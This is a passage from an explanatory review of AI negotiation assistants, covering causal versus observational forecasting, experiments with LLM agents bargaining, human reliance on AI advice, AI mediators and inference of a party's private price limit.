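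The regression in step 3 was trained to distinguish the top 22% of past results from the bottom 22%, and it classified 83% of new dialogues correctly. The test left out the results in between, so it was easier than classifying ordinary negotiations.

For the trial, Zhou and colleagues recruited pairs of online workers and analysed 100 dialogues in each of three conditions. Some sellers had no help, some read a fixed list of tips beforehand, and some had the live coach.

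| | No help | Fixed tips | Live coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Reached agreement | 66% | 51% | 83% |
| Price proposals per seller | 1.32 | 1.08 | 1.93 |
| Price proposals combined with another tactic | 61% | 69% | 96% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the rise from 0.22 to 0.35 as a 59% increase in profit. For the truck, the same rise would mean a price of about $10,730 instead of $9,980, or roughly 8% more. That is still a substantial gain, and the coached sellers also reached agreement more often even though they pushed harder.

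The three conditions ran as separate batches of assignments, so differences between the workers in each batch may have affected the results. The researchers also dropped about a third of the 482 dialogues they collected, most of them for having four turns or fewer. If the coach made quick settlements less common, this exclusion would have removed different kinds of dialogue from each condition.

Even if the whole improvement came from the coach, the trial doesn't show that its predictions were right. Coached sellers also got example sentences and frequent encouragement to hold out for more. No group received suggestions picked at random from the shortlist, so we can't tell whether step 3 added anything. A coach that always gave the advice "decline politely, give a reason and name a higher price" might have done just as well.

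### Observed moves and assigned moves

The regression gives a positive weight to negative sentiment once the price talks have started, as in "Sadly I simply cannot go under 500 dollars." Such refusals may raise the price. But sellers may also refuse more often when the item is popular or the buyer is obviously keen, and they would get a good price then anyway. It is hard to separate the two explanations using the recorded dialogues.

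An example shows how wrong the advice can be. Suppose software learns from 200 recorded negotiations, half of them friendly and half hostile. Friendly talks succeed 80% of the time and hostile ones 30%, whether or not anyone makes a concession. But people concede in 80% of friendly talks and only 20% of hostile ones.

| | Talks with a concession | Of which succeed | Talks without one | Of which succeed |
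|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Hostile | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 100 | 40 |

In a hypothetical set of talks, 70% of those with a concession succeed, compared with 40% of those without one, but conceding has no effect on the outcome. Software that forecasts these rates is perfectly calibrated on such talks, yet its advice to concede is worthless. The success rate would be 55% whether everyone conceded or nobody did.

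Statisticians write the two quantities differently:

P(outcome | history, move) and P(outcome | history, do(move))

The "do" means that someone sets the move from outside instead of observing the moves people chose. A forecaster can use the left-hand expression, but an advisor needs the right-hand one because its advice changes which moves people make.

The mistake can leave the candidate worse off. Suppose a deal is worth 0.75 to the candidate without a concession and 0.70 with one, and the second job offer is worth 0.45. Using the recorded rates, the software calculates an expected value of 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.625 for conceding and 0.57 for holding firm. With the true chance of 55% either way, conceding is worth 0.5875 and holding firm 0.615, because the concession reduces the deal's value without making a deal more likely. If people had instead mostly conceded when talks were already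 failing, the same error would make concessions look harmful.

If the software could tell friendly talks from hostile ones, comparing talks with the same mood would show that conceding makes no difference. But the software has to classify the mood very accurately. At 75% accuracy, the apparent benefit of conceding falls only from 30 percentage points to about 25. At 90% accuracy, 14 points remain. A real negotiation also has many other influences that may not appear in a transcript, such as a rival bidder or a manager's instructions.

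### Who has tested the responses to assigned moves?

The direct way to learn what a move does is to choose it at random and see how people respond. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) looked for studies that did this and also compared the responses with a model's forecasts. They reviewed 113 works from 1999 to 2026 on systems that model other people or agents, along with some on simulating physical environments, and sorted 106 of them by each work's main evaluation.

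| What the main evaluation tests | Works |
|---|---|
| Whether the system can tell what another agent thinks or feels now | 25 |
| Whether the system achieves its goal | 40 |
| Whether it can predict what follows the moves in recorded data | 32 |
| How a person responds to a move that the system or experimenter chose | 9 |

Only two of the nine studies in the last row also scored a suitable forecast of the response, and neither involved negotiation. One predicted how learners would do after a randomly chosen step in a tutoring program, and the other predicted how much people would trust a robot after a randomly assigned demonstration. Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 works that used language models and found none that met their conditions.

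The review includes the bot that Lewis and colleagues built for DealOrNoDeal. The bot chose its messages by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go. Jiang and Wang found that the 2017 paper reported the bot's results but no separate score for its predictions of the partner's replies. The bot could have won points even if its predictions were poor, for instance by rarely compromising.

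Some researchers try to get causal answers from recordings alone. *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (2025) starts from conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. It estimates which persuasion strategies influence which reactions, generates alternative conversations and learns a policy from them. A second model predicted donations of $508.78 for the new conversations, compared with $477.62 in the original ones. But nobody actually had the new conversations, and Jiang and Wang found no test of the second model against real donations.

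The review has limits, and Jiang and Wang don't claim it measures how common the problem is across the field. They broadened their inclusion rule after assembling the sample. One of them coded the whole sample while knowing the hypothesis, although the other independently checked the decisive cases and found the same two positive studies. Both studies turned up only in a later search for such cases, so there may be others. Outside the language-model group, the review counts only each work's main evaluation, so it could have missed a relevant experiment in an appendix.

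#### A one-turn experiment

Jiang and Wang propose a test for a negotiation assistant that bargains with a person. At one preselected turn, a coin flip decides which of two prepared messages the assistant sends. One message concedes a single item, and the other repeats the same offer with a justification. Before the flip, three models estimate the probability that the person will accept in the next reply. The first uses only the conversation so far, the second uses only which message the assistant will send, and the third uses both.

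The researchers would then compare the models' Brier scores. The full model has to beat both of the others. If it beats the model without the message, knowing the message improves the forecast. If it also beats the model without the conversation, it has learned more than which message works better on average.

The friendly and hostile talks show why the coin flip matters. This table compares the misleading forecasts with a constant forecast of 55%. Lower scores are better.

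| Forecast | Brier score on recorded talks | Brier score with random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 70% after a concession, 40% without | 0.225 | 0.270 |
| 55% every time | 0.248 | 0.248 |

The misleading forecasts look like a clear improvement on the recordings, but with random moves they score worse than the constant forecast, and even worse than the 0.25 scored by always predicting 50%.

The experiment covers only the next reply. An employer may reject a concession now and accept the same terms an hour later, or accept a small point and then walk away from the whole deal. Better predictions also may not lead to better decisions. Jiang and Wang point out that in the tutoring study, a model's forecasts on new data improved while the teaching policy chosen with it produced worse results.

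### When knowing more doesn't help

Even if the software predicts exactly what the employer wants, the candidate still has to use that prediction well. Suppose the current offer is $100k, two remote days and an August start, which is worth 0.55 to the candidate, and the software correctly predicts that the employer cares about the start date. If the candidate offers to start in June and asks for nothing in return, the deal's value to the candidate falls to 0.45. If the candidate asks for two more remote days in exchange, it rises to 0.70, and the employer still gains.

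Cosentino and colleagues report that AI agents often make the first kind of offer. They had a buyer and a seller bargain over ten terms of a car purchase, including price, model and warranty, and gave one, both or neither of them a ranked list of the other's priorities. Agents given a list identified those priorities well. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of the informed buyers' stated beliefs about the seller were correct.

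The side that had the knowledge gained little from it. When only the seller was informed, the buyer's average utility rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. With 100 negotiations per condition, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but a sizeable gain for the seller is unlikely. Informing only the buyer changed little for either side.

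Cosentino and colleagues traced the problem to the offers, in which sellers moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting much in return. On average, the final price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave way on the model or the interior and deals where the buyer did. The final price depended much more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price.

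In a second experiment, agents had to plan a trade before every offer by stating what they would give and what they wanted in return. Among informed agents, deals were no more efficient, and the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. Each proposal made sense by itself, but the agents didn't build on one another's proposals. The researchers ran these experiments with Qwen3-235B and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1, both models from 2025.

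#### Knowing the other side's limit

Knowing the other side's reservation value should be even more useful than knowing their priorities, because a buyer who knows the lowest price a seller will accept can offer slightly more and refuse to go higher. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested this with AI agents trading cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

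The table shows what share of the available gain the informed side received. An equal split would be 50%.

| Model on both sides | Seller's share when only the seller knew both limits | Buyer's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

The informed side got the smaller share in all ten cases. When both sides knew both limits, the split was close to even.

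The opening offers explain much of this. A seller's limit for a kilogram of rice could be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10, so a buyer who doesn't know it can open near $1.20 in the hope that the seller will accept. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of negotiations, while agents with full information did so in 5% to 7%. Informed agents made more moderate opening offers and conceded more, so the midpoint favoured the side that started with an unrealistic price.

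Not knowing the other side's limit was fairly safe in this setup, because the two limits never overlapped and a profitable deal always existed. A person who opens with an impossible demand may lose the deal. The agents could also learn to use knowledge of the other side's limit. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a buyer who knew the seller's limit, it moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gain.

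A counterparty designed to exploit a limit can do far more damage. In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), a scripted opponent took an agent's entire gain once the agent revealed its limit.

#### Newer models

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, several of them from late 2026. In one experiment, two copies of a model traded two kinds of resource. The copies knew either how the other side ranked the resources or the exact value of each unit. The table shows how much of the greatest possible joint gain they achieved.

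| Model | Ranking only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

Exact values helped the models that had been missing good trades. GPT-6 Sol already found nearly all of these trades from the rankings, and it used the extra detail to claim a larger share. When the agent that replied second had more room to claim a larger share, exact values raised its gain by 11 percentage points of the maximum and lowered the other agent's by 22.5. Cosentino and colleagues' finding that agents fail to use such information to their own advantage therefore doesn't hold for every current model.

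With ten resources instead of two, however, exact values improved the joint result for nine of the ten models. This suggests that detailed estimates are most useful in negotiations with many issues, where good trades are hard to find.

The rules of a negotiation can matter more than what the negotiators know. In negotiations over a single price with at most six messages, where buyer and seller both knew both limits, Grok 4.7 sellers got 98.7% of the gain when they spoke first and 17.4% when they spoke second. An agent that alone knew the exact values could still end up with less than its uninformed opponent if it moved second.

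In nearly all of these experiments, the same model played both sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also paired models from different providers, and the division of the gain changed by 7 to 18 percentage points when the two models swapped the roles of buyer and seller. A company that tests an advisor only against copies of the same model may therefore misjudge how useful the advisor's estimates are.

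### Forecasts that change the result

Forecasting a deal can change whether it happens. Suppose 100 candidates each have a 40% chance of reaching an agreement if they keep negotiating, and the panel correctly shows them 40%. If half of them get discouraged and take their second offer, only 20 reach a deal instead of 40.

If the developer trains the next version on those results, it will show similar candidates a 20% chance. If three quarters of them then give up, only ten will reach a deal, and the following version will show 10%, even though anyone who keeps negotiating still has a 40% chance. In the extreme case, everyone gives up, the panel shows 0%, and every forecast is correct.

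Manzoor and colleagues built software that tells salespeople when to end a call. It would have this problem if its developers retrained it carelessly, because every call it cut short would be recorded as a failure.

A useful warning can look wrong because it led users to prevent the failure it predicted. Suppose an alarm flags 100 negotiations, 50 of which would fail without any action. Users respond by asking what is bothering the other side, and they save 20 of them. Only 30 then fail, so the alarm seems to have been right 30% of the time instead of 50%. A developer who then makes the alarm less sensitive will remove warnings that were working.

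Advice also changes the language that later systems learn from. Zhou and colleagues found that coached sellers often copied the example sentences almost word for word. A new coach trained on those dialogues might associate the word "would" with higher prices, even though the first coach had suggested the word together with a firm counteroffer and a reason. They didn't train a second coach this way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

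Developers can limit the damage by recording what the software displayed at each turn and what the user did next. They can also hide the forecast in a random tenth of negotiations. In the example with the discouraged candidates, about 40% of the negotiations with a hidden forecast would still end in a deal, no matter how many candidates who saw the forecast gave up.

The hidden group would also show whether the forecast helps its users. If the likely deal is worth 0.6 and the second offer 0.45, as before, continuing to negotiate with a 40% chance of the deal is worth 0.51 on average, provided the second offer stays open, while the candidates who saw an accurate forecast and gave up settled for 0.45.

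## What happens when people negotiate with AI advice

Users can respond wrongly to AI advice in two opposite ways. One is under-reliance, which means ignoring good advice. Suppose the candidate and the employer are about to settle on $100k, two remote days and a July start, which is worth 0.5 to each. The software suggests offering a June start in exchange for two more remote days. The employer would agree, but the candidate dislikes giving up July and ignores the suggestion, and so ends up with a deal worth 0.2 less to the candidate than the suggested one.

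Over-reliance means following wrong advice. If the software has failed to detect that June is already settled, as in the earlier tracking example, it may recommend asking for August. A candidate who insists on August until the employer walks away is left with the second job offer, worth 0.45, instead of a deal worth 0.7.

Developers can't fix both errors by raising or lowering users' trust in the software, because more trust would help the first candidate but hurt the second. Users need some way to tell good advice from bad.

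### Turning down good advice

Zhu and colleagues tested their advisor, coach and delegate on 243 people playing a trading game in groups of three. Each player has chips of several colours and a private value for each colour. On each of nine turns, one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the game picks one of them at random to make the trade. Every group played three games, one with each kind of help, in random order. Players could decline the help on any turn.

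The main outcome was the group's surplus (the value it gained by trading) as a share of the largest possible gain. In an earlier study, groups without AI had reached 53.7%.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in group surplus, in percentage points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Proposals made with the AI's help | 55% | 43% | 49% |

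The remaining 21% of players would choose no AI. One player who preferred the advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

Only access to the delegate produced a statistically significant gain (p = 0.033), and the result is fragile. The p-value rose to 0.10 when Zhu and colleagues corrected for three comparisons. The groups without AI also came from the earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned to play with or without it. The estimate of the gain is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 16 points. Groups with the delegate reached about 62%, while simulated groups made up entirely of AI agents reached 59.5%. This also suggests imprecision, because people still made half of the proposals by hand and it would be surprising if their groups had really outperformed the agents.

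All three kinds of help used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhu and colleagues attribute the different results to what they call a human filter. The model tended to propose trades of about 12 or 13 chips, while people acting alone averaged about 10 and often favoured even swaps that seemed fair. Players who asked the advisor for a proposal changed it 29% of the time. About half of those changes made the trade smaller, and 37% made it larger. The coach had even less influence, because players wrote their own proposal first and changed it only 31% of the time after reading the feedback. When responding to someone else's offer, they kept their initial decision 96% of the time.

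These edits probably weakened some proposals, but the average change was a reduction of only 0.58 chips. The value of the accepted trades suggests that the edits explain little of the delegate's advantage over the advisor.

| Game | Average joint gain, AI-assisted proposals | Average joint gain, manual proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 3.20 (158 trades) | 2.68 (157 trades) |
| Coach | 2.90 (157 trades) | 2.75 (200 trades) |
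| Delegate | 3.29 (160 trades) | 3.11 (186 trades) |

Proposals from the advisor, including those people edited, were worth almost as much as the delegate's. Multiplying each average by the number of trades shows that about 88% of the difference between the advisor and delegate games came from trades people proposed without help. Zhu and colleagues think the delegate's good offers improved the whole market, including the offers people made by hand. But the advisor put about as many good offers into the market, and manual proposals in the advisor games did not improve. The researchers also raise the possibility that skilled players were more likely to play by hand when the alternative was a delegate they couldn't overrule.

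Turning down the help may have been reasonable. Zhu and colleagues deliberately didn't tell players how well the model performed, and its advantage over people was modest. Each reply took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn, which left users of the advisor and the coach less time to think.

Players also had little to add to the AI's advice. Their chip values were fixed numbers, they barely conversed, and they were anonymous strangers who would not meet again. A job candidate might tone down an aggressive proposal because the employer sounded irritated on the phone, or because they will work together for years. In the chip game, such an edit counts only as lost surplus. The experiment therefore provides more support for delegating well-defined trades than for delegating a job negotiation.

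### Following bad advice

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they gave negotiators forecasts or estimates they knew were wrong. Sellers in Zhou and colleagues' study often copied their coach's wording, but nobody gave them deliberately bad advice. The best available evidence on bad advice comes from other kinds of decisions.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. The system combined an assessment based on photographs of the car with one based on its specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the two assessments agreed, which meant that agreement was no evidence that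 the advice was right.

Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, whether or not the advice was correct. Seeing that the assessments conflicted did not change their decisions. Written explanations also made participants follow the advice more often, and their decisions became more accurate.

More accurate decisions don't have to mean that people got better at spotting errors. For a choice between two options, a user's accuracy is:

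accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right advice the user follows, and b is the share of wrong advice the user rejects. Suppose a more persuasive display makes a user follow 10 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong advice.

| | Follows 80% of good advice, rejects 30% of bad | Follows 90% of good advice, rejects 20% of bad |
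|---|---|---|
| Advice is right 75% of the time | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice is right 40% of the time | 50% | 48% |

In the second column, the user is no better at recognising mistakes. Accuracy rises in the first row only because most of the advice is good, and the same display does harm when most of the advice is bad. A company that tests its display with accurate advice could therefore conclude that the display improves judgement when it only makes users more likely to follow advice. To tell the difference, the company would have to include wrong advice in the test and report the two rates separately.

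Negotiation software could easily create the same false reassurance, although judging a car's price is simpler than bargaining over it and nobody on the other side reacts to the judgement. For example, the software might show a job candidate one estimate of the employer's priorities based on the employer's offers and another based on the employer's wording. If salary ranks first in both, the candidate may take this as confirmation, even though both estimates could depend on the same faulty record.

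Advice may also make people less willing to admit uncertainty. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice were less likely to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them withhold judgement more often, but the increase did not differ significantly between those with and without advice. Withholding judgement is often useful in a negotiation. A candidate who can't tell whether $90k is the employer's limit can ask a question or wait a day, but might not think to do either if a panel displays an 80% probability.

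People's stated trust in an adviser is a poor guide to what they will do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, discussed it with another person, or decided without advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three conditions. A donation has no correct amount, so the experiment can't show whether people relied on the advice too much or too little, but it suggests that a satisfaction survey won't reveal either error.

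### Showing estimates during the talks

A display can also help people without telling them what to do. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai tested their green-shaded grid of acceptable options on 32 people who negotiated a lease with GPT-4. Without the grid, participants' payoffs held steady up to three issues, then fell sharply at five and again at seven, but with the grid they did not fall significantly. The grid also brought agreements closer to the efficient ones, by 12.4 points with seven issues and 0.09 with one. For comparison, an option on a single issue, such as which utilities the rent includes, could be worth from 5 to 110 points to the tenant.

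This pattern makes sense, since people can keep track of one issue but not seven. The size of the benefit is less certain because every participant negotiated four times without the grid before using it, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people who had seen the grid couldn't forget what it taught them. A separate group that negotiated all eight times without the grid would have shown how much practice alone helps.

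The published results also contain at least one sign of an error. The paper gives identical statistics for two different questionnaire measures, participants' sense of time pressure and their confidence. This doesn't directly affect the payoff figures, but it is a reason to replicate the study.

Because the shading is only a rough guide, a bright green cell might sometimes mark an option the landlord would refuse. Nobody in this study saw a misleading grid, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would notice one. It also doesn't show whether people come to depend on the grid, because nobody negotiated without it after using it.

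### Coaching before and after a negotiation

Feedback between negotiations avoids some of these problems because the person negotiates without the software. Early work tried to establish what such feedback should cover. *Towards An Autonomous Agent that Provides Automated Feedback on Students' Negotiation Skills* (Johnson, Gratch and DeVault, 2017) turned textbook principles into automatic measures, such as the size of a student's opening demand, the share of offers that dealt with only one issue, and how many more questions the student needed to ask to learn the other side's preferences. Most of the measures correlated with how much people earned against a virtual negotiator, but this doesn't show that teaching someone to make a larger opening demand will improve their results.

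*ACE* (Shea, Kallala and colleagues, 2024) tested feedback in a randomised experiment. Its AI coach looks for eight kinds of mistakes, which the researchers identified with negotiation instructors and from 40 conversations between MBA students. For example, if a buyer has offered $11,000, the seller is asking $14,000 and the buyer's limit is $13,500, the buyer's next offer should be below $12,250, the midpoint between the buyer's last offer and limit. After a practice negotiation, the coach explains each mistake and rewrites the sentence that contained it.

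The 374 participants first bargained with a chatbot over a used car. They then received feedback from the coach, general feedback from GPT-4, or no feedback, before bargaining unaided over a summer sublease.

| Feedback after the first negotiation | Car price | Sublease price |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, from the coach | $12,891 | $7,528 |
| General, from GPT-4 | $12,889 | $7,751 |
| None | $12,948 | $7,827 |

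Buyers who received targeted feedback paid about $300, or 4%, less for the sublease than buyers who received none. General feedback made no significant difference to the price. Yet all three groups reported similar improvement, and the small differences between them were not statistically significant.

This is better evidence of learning than a gain made with the software's help, because the scenario was new and people negotiated without it. But it covers only one later negotiation, soon after the first. The coach's lessons may also have worked especially well against the chatbot. To stop the chatbot from giving in too easily, Shea and colleagues set its price limit partly with the same counteroffer rule they taught the buyers. A human landlord might rent to someone else after a series of tough counteroffers.

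Coaching can also prepare people emotionally, which matters if fear stops them from asking at all. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) had 267 people prepare to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. Some used Trucey, an AI coach that draws on negotiation theory and can play the boss. Others used ChatGPT or a handbook with the same theory as Trucey. The table shows the average change in their questionnaire answers.

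| | Trucey | ChatGPT | Handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negotiating | −0.19 | +0.14 | −0.10 |
| Willingness to start a negotiation | +0.26 | +0.36 | +0.31 |
| Sense of empowerment | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.26 |

The handbook did significantly better than Trucey on empowerment, and people also found it easier to use. In separate interviews with 15 people, many liked that they could skim a complete guide, whereas the AI coaches gave advice in pieces. Some valued using Trucey to rehearse an uncomfortable conversation.

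Duddu and colleagues report that Trucey reduced fear significantly more than ChatGPT did, but their test statistic of 1.8 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Nobody in the study went on to negotiate, so it doesn't show whether feeling prepared helps people get a raise. Willingness to negotiate rose about as much in the handbook group, who read a few pages of good advice, as it did among people who used AI. Without the handbook group, the increase would have looked like a benefit of AI.

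### Improving a deal after both sides have agreed

Yang and Nyarko's mediator looks for a better deal after the parties have settled, and either side can veto what it proposes. The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed this procedure in 1985 and called it post-settlement settlement. An auction experiment that Yang and Nyarko cite supports their case for waiting until after the deal. Suppliers who had already won a contract recommended the buyer's preferred location 94% of the time, compared with 42% for suppliers asked before the auction.

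Yang and Nyarko tested the procedure with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, pairs kept whatever deal they reached. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately for three minutes after the deal and then wrote a replacement deal. Both sides accepted the replacement in 65 of 75 pairs (87%), only one side accepted in nine pairs, and neither side accepted in one.

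The model kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. It added other terms, such as a payment deadline or an agreement on who would handle the transfer. Every proposal contained such terms, compared with 16% of the same pairs' original deals. Satisfaction with the final agreement averaged 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 for pairs without the AI. People also rated their agreements as fairer, but no clearer or easier to carry out.

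Yang and Nyarko take the acceptance rate as evidence that the model routinely found Pareto improvements. The veto gives some support to this, because anyone who expected to lose from the new terms could have refused them without penalty, and neither side had to give up money. But accepting a proposal shows only that a person thought it was at least as good as the old terms, or didn't object to it.

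The set-up also encouraged people to accept. Before the negotiation, Yang and Nyarko told these participants that the AI would look for "win-win improvements". They told everyone that their bonus depended on the quality of the whole agreement, not just the price. A participant might reasonably have assumed that a longer, more professional-looking agreement would earn more, whether or not the terms mattered to the character they were playing.

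The satisfaction result has a similar problem, because only one group had an AI ask about its needs and then present a proposal as an improvement. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that this attention could account for part of the 0.74 points. A fairer comparison would give the other group the same interview and then a reworded version of its original deal.

The most direct test would assign each side a payoff for every possible term. If a pair in the job example settled on the middle option for every term, researchers would know that each side had 0.5. They could check whether the replacement deal was worth 0.7 and 0.6 or only sounded better. The domain study had no such scores, so it doesn't show whether both sides gained, or how much.

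Earlier systems did have scores, and their results were much weaker. Yang and Nyarko report that in a 2016 study of Inspire by Gettinger and colleagues, 52 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal entered the post-settlement phase and 21 improved their agreement. In Rangaswamy and Shell's study, six of 14 such pairs reopened the deal and three improved it.

| System | Pairs offered a better deal | Pairs that changed their deal | What counted as success |
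|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation Assistant, 1997 | 14 | 3 (21%) | An improvement on the parties' stated utilities |
| Inspire, 2016 | 163 | 21 (13%) | An improvement on the parties' stated utilities |
| GPT-4.1 as mediator, 2026 | 75 | 65 (87%) | Acceptance by both parties |

The 87% and the 13% measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that the language model was nearly seven times as good. Inspire's users also had to choose to enter the extra phase, while the interview was part of the domain experiment for every pair in that group.

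Still, the newer procedure fixes several known weaknesses of Inspire, which relied on old preference ratings and made users bargain with each other again to get the improvement. Only about half of the pairs that entered that phase exchanged two or more messages. In the newer procedure, the language model drafted the whole agreement, and people only had to answer questions about what they wanted at the end of the talks and press a button. The reduced effort could explain much of the higher uptake, even if the new terms were worth little.

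### When the other side knows about the AI

The mediator in the domain study worked openly for both sides. People may react differently to an AI that represents only their opponent. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested this with 2,234 people in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but everyone was human, and players could not see their own label.

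In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round than those with the human label (£0.73 compared with £0.88). Part of the gap arose because AI-labelled players were included in fewer final agreements (83.5%, compared with 88.2% for human-labelled players), but about 71% of it came from the worse terms they got when they were included. The bias was visible in opening offers, where human-labelled players facing one opponent of each kind offered an average of 3.3 points to the human-labelled opponent and 2.4 to the AI-labelled one.

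Telling players that the AI was acting on behalf of a person did not clearly help. The gap was £0.16 per round when the instructions described the AI as independent and £0.15 when they described it as a delegate. The results don't rule out a small benefit.

In the chip-trading game, Zhu and colleagues hid all AI use from the other players. Access to the delegate raised the average player's own gain by about 16%, though this estimate was not statistically significant. An 18% penalty for visible AI use could cancel a benefit of that size. The two games are too different for a direct calculation, but Zhu and colleagues warn that the delegate's benefits might disappear if the other players knew about it.

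Players in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment saw only the labels "human" and "AI", so the results don't show how people treat a human with an AI adviser. A candidate who reads AI suggestions but writes every message personally may never look like an AI to the employer. If the employer finds out, it might offer less, as the players did when they saw "AI", or it might not care, because a person is still making the decisions.

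## Revealing a party's private limit

People usually hide the worst deal they would accept, but the other side may be able to infer it. A buyer's questions, concessions and hesitations all reveal something about what the buyer would pay, and software can collect these clues systematically.

### What a known limit is worth

Suppose a seller can supply an item for $100, and buyers' limits are spread evenly from $100 to $200. The seller names one price, and each buyer takes it or leaves. At a price of p, the average profit per buyer is:

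(p − 100)(200 − p) / 100

The first bracket is the profit on a sale, and the rest is the share of buyers who accept. The most profitable price is $150. Half of the buyers accept it, so the average profit is $25 per buyer. Those who accept would have paid $175 on average, so they gain $25 each, or $12.50 averaged over all buyers. The other half would have paid more than the item cost, and the gains lost from these missed trades average $12.50 over all buyers.

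A seller who knows every buyer's limit can charge each buyer exactly that amount. Every trade then happens, and the seller gets $50 on average while the buyers gain nothing.

Real estimates contain errors. Suppose the seller's estimate is $10 too high for half of the buyers and $10 too low for the rest. The seller never charges less than $100.

| What the seller charges | Seller's average profit | Buyers' average gain | Lost in missed trades |
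|---|---|---|---|
| $150 to everyone | $25.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Each buyer's exact limit | $50.00 | $0 | $0 |
| The estimate | $20.25 | $4.75 | $25.00 |
| The estimate minus $10 | $41.00 | $9.00 | $0 |

A seller who charges the full estimate of a buyer's limit does worse than one who has no estimate, because every estimate that is too high loses a sale. A small discount solves this problem, so errors in the software protect buyers only a little, provided the seller knows how large the errors usually are. A seller who can haggle loses even less from a high estimate, because the seller can lower the price after a refusal if the buyer is still there.

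Buyers with high limits lose the most. A buyer who would pay up to $190 gains $40 at the uniform price of $150, but at most $20 in the last row. A buyer who would pay only up to $120 wouldn't buy at $150, but in the last row gets the item for $100 or $120.

Openness would prevent the missed trades in the first row. A rule fixing the price at $100 would also prevent them, though the seller would earn nothing. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) showed that no such rule is available in general when both sides have private limits. As Miceli-Barone and colleagues summarise the result, no procedure can guarantee efficient trade if people must be willing to take part and have reason to report their limits honestly. The result also assumes that nobody subsidises the trade from outside.

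Suppose the seller's cost could also be anywhere from $100 to $200. Making every worthwhile trade would create $16.67 per pair on average, but the best possible procedure creates only $14.06 because it misses every trade worth less than $25. In one such procedure, both sides write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In the standard solution, a buyer with a limit of $160 writes about $148, and a seller with a cost of $140 writes about $152. They miss a deal worth $20 because each is trying to get a better price.

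*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes a bonus, funded from outside the negotiation, that makes an honest bid each side's best strategy. The paper's subtitle refers to "persistent bid shading", so people apparently resist bidding honestly even with the bonus.

### Inferring a limit from how a buyer shops

In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested whether a conversation reveals willingness to pay when nobody mentions a budget. They had AI agents shop for wireless headphones on behalf of invented consumers, each assigned a willingness to pay between $50 and $500. Some agents received a written profile without a dollar figure. For example, the $50 consumer was a graduate student on a very tight budget, and the $200 consumer was a consultant who travels often. Other agents received only a maximum budget and an instruction to keep it strictly confidential.

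The agent talked to an AI sales assistant for up to four turns. A separate AI agent then read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay. The researchers ran 60 conversations for each target and type of instruction, or 720 in total.

| Target | Average estimate, profile | Average estimate, profile with prices removed from the transcript | Average estimate, confidential budget |
|---|---|---|---|
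| $50 | $88 | $161 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $211 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $310 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $440 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $775 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $1,390 | $222 |

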